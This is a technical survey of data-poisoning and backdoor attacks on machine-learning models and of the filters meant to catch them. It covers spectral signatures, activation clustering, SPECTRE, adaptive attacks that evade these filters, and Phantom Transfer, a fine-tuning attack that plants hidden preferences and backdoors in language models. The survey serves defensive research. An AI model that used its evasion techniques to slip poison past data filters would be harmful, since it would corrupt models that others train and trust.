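| Testing a mean (Canonne and colleagues) | Low-degree algorithms | None | Proved |

### Fast algorithms for classification

Fast algorithms for classification have recently improved a great deal. Researchers had long known how to learn quickly when an attacker changes only labels, provided a low-degree polynomial approximates the true rule. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same method works under bounded contamination, where the attacker can also change the inputs, if the learner filters the data first. Many had believed that it would fail in this setting. With filtering, the error is at most 2η + ε.

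The learner works only if the clean inputs follow a known kind of distribution. It looks for a low-degree polynomial that should be small on clean inputs but has a large average on the training data. Poison must cause the excess, so the learner removes examples where the polynomial exceeds a threshold, and repeats until it finds no more such polynomials. It then fits a polynomial to the labels of the remaining examples and uses it to classify.

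Without the filter, a single poisoned example could ruin the fit, because a polynomial can take very large values far from the center of the data. The filter removes enough poisoned examples that the rest can add only a limited amount to the error.

In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues reduced the error to η + ε using an algorithm that replaces Blanc's slow search with repeated rounds. In each round, it classifies by a weighted majority vote of candidate rules. It then gives more weight to any candidate on which the classifier's error exceeds the amount of poison needed to make that candidate fit the data. The final classifier picks one of the rounds at random.

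The guarantee requires clean inputs that follow a fixed distribution with well-behaved polynomials, such as a Gaussian, and a sample of unlabeled inputs from that distribution that the attacker has not touched. The defender of a network may not have either. Some assumption about the distribution is probably unavoidable, since there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can learn even linear rules with wrong labels under every possible distribution.

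The running time is a bigger obstacle. For a single linear rule on d features, it is d raised to a power of about 1/ε², up to constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.1, the power is about 100, so even ten features would take around 10^100 steps. An ε of 0.1 is also too large to be useful against a 3 percent attacker (η = 0.03), because lowering the error from 2η to η removes only three percentage points, while ε adds ten. Making ε as small as η would raise the power above 1,000. Theorists count the algorithm as efficient because its running time is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but nobody could run it at these settings.

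Klivans and colleagues also give a version that runs in polynomial time if the learner can call a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on any dataset. This is closer to practice, since training a network attempts something similar, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best rule. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension divided by ε⁴, so at ε = 0.1 it is more than 10,000 times the VC dimension. For a large network, whose VC dimension can exceed the number of training images, the theorem would require thousands of times more data than the defender has.

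### What carries over to networks

In all of these theorems, the learner knows the feature space before it sees any data, and the attacker can choose where in that space to put the poison but cannot change the space. A deep network instead learns its features during training, from data that includes the poison. If the defender then uses those features to filter the training set, the attacker has already influenced the features that the filter uses.

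A clean reference sample only partly solves this problem. The defender can run trusted images through the trained network to see how their representations are distributed. But the network was fitted to the training images, not the trusted ones, so the representations of even clean training images may be distributed differently. The theorems assume that clean training inputs and reference inputs come from the same distribution. A defender who computes features with a separate network, trained only on trusted data, comes closer to meeting this assumption, but the final network still learns its own features from the data that the filter keeps.

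The filters' guarantees don't cover backdoors either. Cutting the poison from 3 percent to 0.1 percent does nearly everything needed to estimate the mean accurately, but 0.1 percent is still more than ten times the share that planted the backdoor in the face-recognition experiment.

The assumption of fixed features also limits what the lower bounds imply for deep networks. In the hidden-direction proof, the attacker places points precisely enough to match several moments at once. Someone poisoning a network controls pixels and labels, and may not be able to produce an image with exactly the representation the proof requires. But they can influence the features themselves, which the attacker in the proof cannot. The lower bounds therefore don't determine how well a fast defender of a network can do.

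## How do filters find poison in a network's learned representations?

Backdoors are hard to find in raw images because a small trigger changes an image far less than ordinary differences in lighting or background do. Most filters therefore search the learned representations. They assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups there. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training tends to produce this separation because the trigger alone is enough to predict a poisoned image's label, so the network learns to amplify it. When they ran their filter on raw pixels, it could not detect the trigger.

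### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. One of their attacks adds pictures of cars that have a single brown pixel in the middle and are labeled "cat".

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including the poison.
2. Compute the learned representation of every image labeled "cat".
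3. Subtract the average of these vectors from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the centered vectors vary most, called the top singular direction.
5. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

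The defender needs no trusted images and does not have to know the trigger or the target class, but Step 6 requires a rough upper limit on the amount of poison.

The filter handles each class separately, so the relevant η is the poisoned share of one class. If an attacker adds 150 images to a class with 5,000 clean ones, η is 150/5,150, or about 2.9 percent, even though the poison makes up only 0.3 percent of the whole dataset.

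Suppose that the clean and the poisoned representations each have variance at most σ² in every direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/η. That is, some cutoff score has less than a fraction η of the clean images above it and less than a fraction η of the poisoned images below it. With 150 poisoned images, 6σ²/η is 206σ², so the guarantee requires the means to be at least about 14σ apart.

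The proof compares the variance within two groups to the variance created by mixing them. Mixing groups with different means adds η(1 − η) times the squared distance between the means to the variance along the line joining them. In the example, this adds 5.8σ². The top direction has at least as much variance as any other, so its variance is at least 5.8σ². Variation within the groups accounts for at most σ² of that. At least 4.8σ² must therefore come from the distance between the means, so they must be at least 13σ apart along the top direction.

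By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction η of any group lies more than σ/√η from the group's mean in a given direction. In the example, that distance is 5.9σ, so nearly all the clean images and nearly all the poisoned images are within 5.9σ of their own group's mean. The two means are 13σ apart, slightly more than twice that distance, so a cutoff between them can separate nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the clean ones.

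Even with this guarantee, the filter can miss many poisoned images. About 145 clean images could still score above the cutoff, and they could have the highest scores. A defender who expects 150 poisoned images removes the 225 images with the highest scores. In the worst case, those would be the 145 clean images and only 80 poisoned ones.

The same arithmetic shows when the filter can fail completely. Suppose the clean images have variance σ² in some direction unrelated to the trigger, such as background darkness. If the clean and poisoned means are less than about 6σ apart, the poison adds less than σ² to the variance along its own direction, so the top direction may be background darkness instead. The filter would then remove 225 images with unusual backgrounds and leave most of the poison in place.

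Between 6σ and 14σ, the filter may work, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it. Tran and colleagues' experiments seem to fall in the equivalent range for their η. In one attack, on planes labeled as birds, the poison shifted the class's average representation by 6.2 units. If the attack used 500 poisoned images (η = 9.1 percent), their mean was about 68 units from the mean of the clean images. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 units in their widest direction, so the distance was about 4σ, between the thresholds of 3.5σ and 8.1σ for this η. The filter still caught all but 7 of the 500 images.

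With 250 poisoned images, most of the attacks Tran and colleagues tried succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one attack with the target label "cat", even the network trained on clean data labeled 8 percent of the marked images as cats. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean images more varied.

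### How small a gap can any filter detect?

A defender who knows only that the clean data has variance at most σ² in every direction cannot do much better. As with the σ√η limit on mean estimation, this assumption allows a small group of clean points to lie σ/√η from the rest. Here, that group could be 150 unusual but genuine images almost 6σ away, and the defender could not tell from the assumption alone whether they were poison.

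*Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes the corresponding limit for sorting data into k equal-sized groups. If we assume only that each group's variance is bounded, accurate sorting is impossible in the worst case unless the group means are much more than σ√k apart. Each group is 1/k of the data, so this limit is also σ divided by the square root of the group's share. The 14σ guarantee for spectral signatures is therefore only about 2.4 times the 6σ below which no filter is sure to succeed.

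A defender who knows more about the clean data can detect smaller gaps. If the defender knows that the clean representations follow a bell curve along the poison's direction, they can expect only about 7 of the 5,000 clean images to be more than 3σ above the mean. If the poison is centered at 3σ, about 75 of the 150 poisoned images are also beyond that point, so they would be easy to notice.

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for a filter that works like SPECTRE, described below. The proof assumes that both groups are Gaussian and that the poison is less spread out than the clean data in every direction. The filter then removes most of the poison if the means are at least a constant times √log(1/η) apart, measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the line between them.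 At η = 2.9 percent, √log(1/η) is 1.9, compared with 5.9 for 1/√η. The constants are unknown, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement a defender would see.

The theorem also requires on the order of d²/η³ examples in d dimensions. Even with d = 10, that is about 4 million examples when η is 2.9 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

### Activation clustering

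Spectral signatures look for a single direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering at about the same time. This method instead tries to divide each class into a clean cluster and a poisoned one.

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and records the last hidden layer's output for every training image. For each class, the defender reduces these vectors to about ten dimensions and runs 2-means, which splits them into two clusters and tries to minimize the total squared distance from each vector to its cluster's center. Because 2-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, the defender still has to decide whether either one is poison.

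One test compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes usually split roughly in half, and never more unevenly than 70 to 30 in these experiments. When 15 percent of a class was poisoned, the smaller cluster usually contained about 15 percent of the images. A more reliable but slower test is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. On handwritten digits, the new network assigned 90 to 98 percent of each poisoned cluster to the digit that the attacker had started from. It gave more than half the images in clean clusters their existing label.

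Chen and colleagues also tested the method on road signs, with a picture of a Post-it note as the trigger, and on film reviews, where they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative. The method found all the poison in both datasets and almost all of it in the digits. But these were large attacks, in which 10 to 33 percent of the target class was poison. On the road signs, they could not plant a backdoor with 10 percent or less.

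2-means has more trouble isolating the poison when the attack is smaller. Separating the poison from the clean images reduces the average squared distance by η(1 − η) times the squared gap between their means, the same quantity as in the proof for spectral signatures. Cutting a bell-shaped class in half across its widest direction reduces it by about 0.64σ². When 15 percent of a class is poison, separating the poison gives the larger reduction if the gap is more than about 2.2σ. With 150 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, the gap must be more than about 4.7σ; otherwise, 2-means tends to cut through the clean images.

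### SPECTRE

Both methods depend on how large the gap is compared with the clean data's spread along its widest direction, so they may miss poison that lies along a direction in which clean images hardly vary. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with German traffic signs and an attack whose poisoned images look like correctly labeled members of the target class. A classifier trained on the top components of the representations, with labels marking which images were poisoned, still misclassified many of them.

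*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by rescaling the data. Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 150 poisoned images lie 15 units away in the narrow direction. The variance is 100 in the wide direction but only about 7 in the narrow one, even with the poison included, so spectral signatures would use the wrong direction. If the defender divides each direction by its clean standard deviation, the variance falls to 1 in the wide direction and stays at about 7 in the narrow one. The narrow direction is now the top direction, and the poison lies 15 clean standard deviations away along it, which is enough for the lemma's guarantee.

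The defender has to estimate the clean standard deviations from poisoned data. The ordinary sample covariance works poorly because the poison inflates the variance in its own direction, and rescaling then shrinks the gap that the filter relies on. SPECTRE instead uses a robust covariance estimator from the line of work that began with the fast mean estimators of 2016. This estimator repeatedly removes points that make the data look unlike a Gaussian.

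In one experiment with 125 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the filter removed none of the poisoned images without rescaling, 51 with ordinary rescaling, and 124 with robust rescaling.

Robust covariance estimation needs on the order of d²/η² examples. The representations in these experiments have 4,096 coordinates, so at η = 2.9 percent the estimator would need about 20 billion images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto its k directions of greatest variance. Even k = 20 would need roughly 470,000 images, so the estimator's guarantee does not cover the filter as Hayase and colleagues use it.

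Choosing k is also difficult. SPECTRE worked well against one attack only when k was at most about 55, but needed a k of at least 85 against another. It therefore tries many values and keeps the one whose removed images stand out most from the rest. It then scores each image by combining its distance along the top rescaled direction with its total distance from the center, because the poison may be spread over several directions.

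The projection brings back some of the original problem, because the poison's direction must be among the k directions that SPECTRE keeps. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a mixture of one wide group and two tight groups that are close together. The direction that separates the tight groups has less variance than any direction in which the wide group varies. An algorithm that keeps only the directions with the most variance would have to keep a constant fraction of all directions to distinguish the two tight groups.

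SPECTRE nevertheless did much better than the older filters in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many poisoned images each filter removed when the attacker put a one-pixel trigger on pictures of trucks and labeled them "deer". The second column gives the distance below which the poison is not guaranteed to determine the top direction.

| Poisoned images | Distance | Attack success without a filter | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
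|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5σ | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 4.7σ | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 6.5σ | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 9.1σ | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |

The theory predicts the sharp drop for spectral signatures if the gap stays about the same while the required distance grows. With 125 poisoned images, the filter removed only clean deer, which raised the poisoned share of the class, and the attack success rate rose from 63 to 83 percent. Activation clustering also did badly, even though Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster contained more poison.

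A filter only needs to catch poison when there is enough of it to plant a backdoor. With 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none of them, but the attack succeeded only 0.1 percent of the time. Spectral signatures missed most of the poison across a range of amounts at which the attack still worked, whereas SPECTRE caught the poison across almost all of that range.

SPECTRE was less reliable with other pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues also tested a trigger made of three pixels, where each poisoned image carries one pixel and the attacker uses all three at test time. For one pair of classes, SPECTRE removed none of the 125 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 35 percent of the time after filtering. For another pair, it removed only one, and the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations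 in an earlier layer.

### A comparison on six standard attacks

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared the filters on CIFAR-10 against six attacks it classifies as non-adaptive, meaning the attacker does not tailor the poison to the filter. Each attack used 150 mislabeled or modified images in the target class. The table gives each filter's elimination rate (the share of poisoned images it removed) and the attack success rate with no filter and after SPECTRE.

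| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (faint picture over the whole image) | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| BadNet (small patch) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| ISSBA (trigger differs for each image) | 63.5% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs for each image) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 7.7% |
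| CL (labels look correct) | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| TaCT (works on one source class) | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 96.5% | 1.7% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96 percent of the poison in every case and only 0.2 percent of the clean images. Spectral signatures removed more than 4 percent of the clean images, mainly because they remove images from all ten classes, while SPECTRE removes them only from the class that looks most suspicious. These figures somewhat favor the filters, because Qi and colleagues ran each filter on networks trained with and without random changes to the images, such as flips and crops, and reported the better result. A real defender would not know which of the two to choose.

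The share of poisoned images a filter removes does not by itself determine whether a backdoor survives. Spectral signatures left about 55 poisoned images in the dataset for each of two attacks, ISSBA and TaCT. After retraining, ISSBA succeeded only 1.1 percent of the time, but TaCT still succeeded 96.4 percent of the time.

Small amounts of leftover poison also do more harm if training continues. In the paper that contains the Gaussian theorem, Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. A little poison got past the filter in each round. With 15 percent of clients poisoned, the attack on a model for handwritten digits reached a 99 percent success rate after 1,200 rounds.

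SPECTRE's results on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to every dataset. On German traffic signs, Qi and colleagues found that it removed all the poison from BadNet but none from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. Spectral signatures removed 71 to 98 percent of the poison from those three attacks, but also removed about 18 percent of the clean images. SPECTRE may have failed on the three attacks because it picked the wrong class to filter, which would have made it miss all of the poison however well the poisoned and clean images separated.

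## What assumptions failed when attackers adapted to the filters?

Most of the attackers described so far did not try to get past a filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defense will be used and designs the poison to evade it. Every filter depends on some assumption about how poison differs from clean data, so an adaptive attacker looks for poison that violates that assumption and still works.

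### Outlier removal for simple classifiers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters that remove outliers. The filters protected a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training reliably finds this model's best fit to the data, so bad training cannot explain why the filters failed. The attacker wanted to raise the average error and could only add examples, but knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method.

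Each filter gave every example a score and removed the 5 percent of each class with the highest scores. The scores were:

- distance filter: how far the example is from the average of its class
- slab filter: the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages
- loss filter: how badly a model trained on all the data, poison included, fits the example
- subspace filter: how far the example lies outside the main directions in which the data varies
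- neighbor filter: the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbor

The attacker added only 3 percent poison, so a filter that ranked the examples correctly could have removed nearly all of it. The table shows the error that remained with whichever filter worked best.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
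| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (pictures of dogs or fish) | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s or 7s) | 13,007 | 0.7% | little change |

Adding about 124 emails to the Enron data was enough to make the classifier misclassify almost a quarter of its test messages. Koh and colleagues also tried older attacks whose designers had not considered defenses, and the filters stopped all of them.

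The neighbor, subspace and loss filters all flag examples that are unusual compared with the rest of the data, which includes the other poisoned examples. An attacker can therefore influence what counts as normal by making the poisoned examples similar to each other. These examples can then be close neighbors, shift the main directions of variation and cause the model to fit the whole group.

The distance and slab filters are harder to influence in this way, because 3 percent of poison hardly moves a class average. They depend instead on the assumption that an example within the normal range can't do much damage. On three of the datasets, the attacker stayed within that range and still did a lot of damage. The assumption held much better on the handwritten digits. One percent of poison raised the error to 4 percent without the slab filter, but the attacker achieved almost nothing when the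 filter was used.

The loss filter's effectiveness depended the most on what the attacker knew. An attack by Koh and colleagues that ignored this filter raised the Enron error to only 10 percent. The filter also recovered much of its effect when the defender trained the model slightly differently than the attacker expected, for example with a single pass over the data. The attacks remained effective against the other four filters. A defender could keep the training method secret, but an attacker who suspects this can choose poison with a wider margin of safety.

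Stronger regularization did not solve the problem either. Regularization penalizes large weights and is the usual way to limit how strongly a model reacts to any single example. With the distance filter in place, increasing it generally raised the error, because the more restricted model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data. This also suggests the attacks did not depend on the model memorizing its training set.

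These experiments use simple models, and the Dogfish attack has an unrealistic advantage. The inputs are vectors from a neural network, and the attacker could choose any vector. A real attacker would have to find a picture that produces the chosen vector.

### Poison that blends into the learned representations

In a deep network, the attacker can also influence the representations that the filter examines. Qi and colleagues used this influence to attack the assumption of latent separability. Their attacker controls part of the training data but not the training process.

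Ordinary poison stands out because the network amplifies the trigger. Qi and colleagues designed poison that makes the network less likely to rely on the trigger alone. The representation of a poisoned image then depends on both the trigger and what the picture shows, so it is closer to those of clean images.

One of the two adaptive attacks blends a faint picture into the image, and the other uses small patches. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabeled images. Another filter, SCAn, looks for two groups within a class.

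| Filter | Poison removed (blended) | Attack success afterward (blended) | Poison removed (patches) | Attack success afterward (patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 78.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96 percent of the poison from each of the six ordinary attacks in the same study. Against the two adaptive attacks, it found about 10 of the 150 poisoned images in one and none in the other. Spectral signatures did slightly better, but they also removed 4.5 percent of the clean images. They caught only two or three times as much poison as removing images at random at that rate would have.

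The attacker also controlled some correctly labeled images that helped with the concealment, and the elimination rates exclude these images. Even with them included, the attacker controlled less than 1 percent of the dataset.

Hiding the poison made the backdoor weaker. When the blended attack used no concealing images, SPECTRE removed 67 percent of the poison, and the attack succeeded 89 percent of the time without filtering. With the most concealment that Qi and colleagues tried, SPECTRE removed nothing, but the success rate without filtering was only 56.5 percent. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work nearly every time would have to accept some risk of detection, at least with this kind of trigger. The patch attack had less of this problem, since it succeeded 97.5 percent of the time and still got past every filter.

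The small number of poisoned images does not explain the result. Qi and colleagues also ran the ordinary blended attack with only 50 poisoned images, and SPECTRE removed 84 percent of them, cutting the attack success rate from 70 to 9 percent.

The filters began to work again on the adaptive attacks when the attacker added about 1,000 mislabeled images, roughly a sixth of the target class. Qi and colleagues think that when so many images contain the trigger, the network learns a strong signal for it despite the concealment. This limits how much poison an attacker can hide, but it gives the defender little protection, because 150 images were already enough for a successful attack.

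Qi and colleagues also tested whether the representations of poisoned and clean images still differed. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using labels that marked which images were poisoned. The groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. Fitting the boundary with known labels tends to exaggerate the difference somewhat. So the filters failed at least partly because they could not find the right direction without the labels. The experiment does not establish whether a better filter could have found it.

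Other researchers have made the two groups completely indistinguishable, but their attackers controlled the training process as well as the data. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can do the same.

### Defenses that failed without an adaptive attacker

A filter that fails against an adaptive attack may also fail against an ordinary one, so adaptation may not fully explain the failure. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *SoK*. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from nine leading conferences and tested 15 defenses.

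Abad and colleagues found that only about 58 percent of the papers they counted considered an adaptive attacker, with 55 percent at AI conferences and 67 percent at security conferences. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that such tests almost never happen. But they counted any paper that considered an adaptive attacker, however weak the attack, so the figure probably overstates how many defenses have faced a serious one.

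The ordinary tests were also narrow. More than 73 percent of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only about 20 percent on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The five most commonly used attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues tested 15 defenses against five published attacks on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Some of the defenses filter the training data, while others change how the network trains or repair it afterward. The attacks were not tailored to any of the defenses, and each defense was left at its default settings.

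On CIFAR-100, after filtering with spectral signatures, attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time on average when 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned and 95 percent of the time when 20 percent was. Some of the attacks were weak, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the filter removed much poison. One attack that slightly warps the image succeeded only 43 percent of the time on average with no defense.

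On ImageNet-1K, attacks still succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time after filtering with spectral signatures. These figures are harder to interpret because the networks trained after filtering labeled only about 15 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 64 to 82 percent for undefended networks. Even with no poison in the data, accuracy after filtering was 0.1 percent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Something other than missed poison had gone wrong, possibly the default settings.

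Metasift, which tries to select a clean part of the dataset, was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet-1K, where it kept attack success below 2 percent and accuracy around 71 percent. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy fell to about 12 percent, and attack success reached 68 percent at the highest level of poisoning.

These experiments contradicted the assumption that a defense tuned on one dataset would work on another. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they are, but a defender with a new dataset would still have to choose settings, usually without knowing which images are poisoned. When they repeated one experiment ten times, attack success also varied widely for more than half of the defenses, so a single good result is weak evidence that a filter works.

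### A dataset with no clean majority

Filters usually rely on most of the data being clean, so that the poison is a detectable minority. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models in which this condition doesn't hold. The attacker poisons fine-tuning data, the prompts and answers that developers use to adjust a model after its main training, to make the model favor a particular target. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

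The poison consists of short, ordinary-looking answers written by another language model that already favors a particular target. Open references to the target are removed before training. When asked for their favorite religion, president, leader or country, models trained on these answers named the target 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.25 percent for models trained on clean answers.

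The attack survived all ten data-level defenses that Draganov and colleagues tried, as well as a control that removed 10 percent of the examples at random. Some of the defenses looked for unusual words or asked a language model to judge each example. These methods had found all the poison in a standard backdoor dataset, but they flagged less than 6 percent of the poison in this attack, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. Giving the judge a full description of the attack and its target made little difference. After that judge's filtering, the attack still succeeded 48 percent of the time on average.

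Paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrote every answer, was the most effective of the six main defenses and reduced the average success rate to 36 percent. Some of the preference therefore seems to depend on exact wording, but much of it survives a rewrite.

Draganov and colleagues also tried the filters from image classification, along with a classifier trained to recognize the poison. The table compares attack success on one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, with the result of removing data at random. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

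| Target | Random removal | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Poison classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 72% | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 78% | 64% | 82% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 65% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random removal. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so removing some of them could not have worked, whichever filter chose them. The filters also used vectors from a separate sentence encoder instead of the representations of the model being trained, so the result is weak evidence about whether that model separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

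A second version of the attack plants a backdoor that makes the model favor Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. Half of that dataset was clean, and neither paraphrasing nor the fully informed judge stopped the attack. This is better evidence against those two defenses, although half is still a very large share for an attacker to control.

In a separate experiment, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The attack is therefore a realistic threat from someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, but someone who can add only a few examples to a large dataset would probably achieve much less.

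Draganov and colleagues trained the poison classifier on clean examples and real poison for the same four targets, which no ordinary defender would have. They then tested how well it sorted new examples into the five groups. They give its accuracy as roughly 30 percent in the main text and 40 percent in an appendix, while guessing would achieve 20 percent. Removing everything it labeled as poison stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three. The filtered datasets had about 4,300 to 12,000 examples each, far fewer than those in the main experiments, and their smaller size may account for some of the drop in attack success.

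A classifier this weak cannot reliably pick out individual poisoned examples, but it might still detect a poisoned dataset. Suppose it recognizes one target's examples 30 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such examples, it would label about 300 correctly, whereas guessing would get about 200, plus or minus 13. A defender with this classifier could reject the whole dataset without knowing which examples were poisoned, but would need samples of the poison in advance to get the classifier.

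Questioning the trained model sometimes worked better than inspecting its data. A language model that judged the answers found something wrong in every test of the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30 percent of tests on a clean model. The judge did much worse on the backdoored models.

The table lists the assumption behind each defense and how that assumption failed. The failures that Abad and colleagues measured did not involve an adaptive attacker.

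| Study | Defense | Assumption | How it failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Neighbor, subspace and loss filters | Each poisoned example looks unusual | Poisoned examples made one another look normal | Enron error rose from 3% to 24% or more |
| Koh and colleagues | Distance and slab filters | Examples in the normal range do little harm | Poison stayed in the range and did harm | Same on Enron; little effect on MNIST-1-7 |
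| Qi and colleagues | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Latent separability | The network no longer relied on the trigger alone | At most 13%, 0% and 7% of poison removed |
| Abad and colleagues | Spectral signatures at default settings | Settings work on new datasets | Harder datasets, ordinary attacks | 41–95% attack success on CIFAR-100 |
| Draganov and colleagues | Word counts and language-model judges | Poison has suspicious words or content | Answers looked ordinary | 48–53% average attack success |
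| Draganov and colleagues | Paraphrasing | The effect depends on exact wording | The preference survived rewriting | 36% average attack success |
| Draganov and colleagues | Spectral signatures with an outside encoder | Most of the data is clean | All of the data was poisoned | 36–78% attack success |
| Draganov and colleagues | Classifier trained on real poison | Single examples reveal the poison | The signal in each example was weak | One of four attacks stopped |

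## Is poison distinguishable from ordinary features of the data?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can detect poison without assuming something about how it differs from clean data. A trigger is one more feature that predicts a label, like whiskers or a striped coat, and nothing in the data marks it as malicious. An adaptive attacker can therefore try to violate whatever assumption a filter makes.

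### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Networks trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The poisoned images are correctly labeled, and they are plausible because some cats do wear hats. A filter that removed pictures of cats in hats would also remove genuine photographs.

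An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture is enough to make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding by Liu and colleagues for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to an image makes a network more likely to classify it as "deer".

Such natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data. One natural trigger was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, a fifth the size of the planted trigger it resembled. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) used objects already present in ordinary photographs as triggers, and the resulting backdoors worked well while reducing accuracy on clean inputs only slightly.

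Natural triggers also cause false alarms. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of TrojAI, a competition to detect backdoors in finished models, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The paper also proposes a way to tell them apart, so they may still differ in ways that a better detector could use.

People can often tell the difference by using knowledge from outside the dataset. For example, they know that a tennis ball is part of what a picture shows and that a yellow square has nothing to do with speed limits. But this knowledge is itself an assumption about what the labels should depend on.

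### An impossibility theorem

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves a formal version of the argument. The defender sees the whole training set, knows the exact distribution of clean data, and must decide whether a fraction η of the examples came from some other distribution. The only restriction on the attacker is that the clean and poisoned distributions must have little overlap.

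If there are infinitely many possible inputs, for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than random guessing. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the detector needs a dataset whose size is roughly the square root of that number. For images of the size used in CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 10 percent and an overlap of 0.1 percent, it needs at least 10^3697 images.

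The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose that clean images are pure noise, with every pattern of pixels equally likely, and that the attacker draws images from a secret list containing one in every thousand patterns. These images also look like noise, so the defender can notice the list only when images start to repeat. Repeats become likely once the number of draws reaches about the square root of the list's length.

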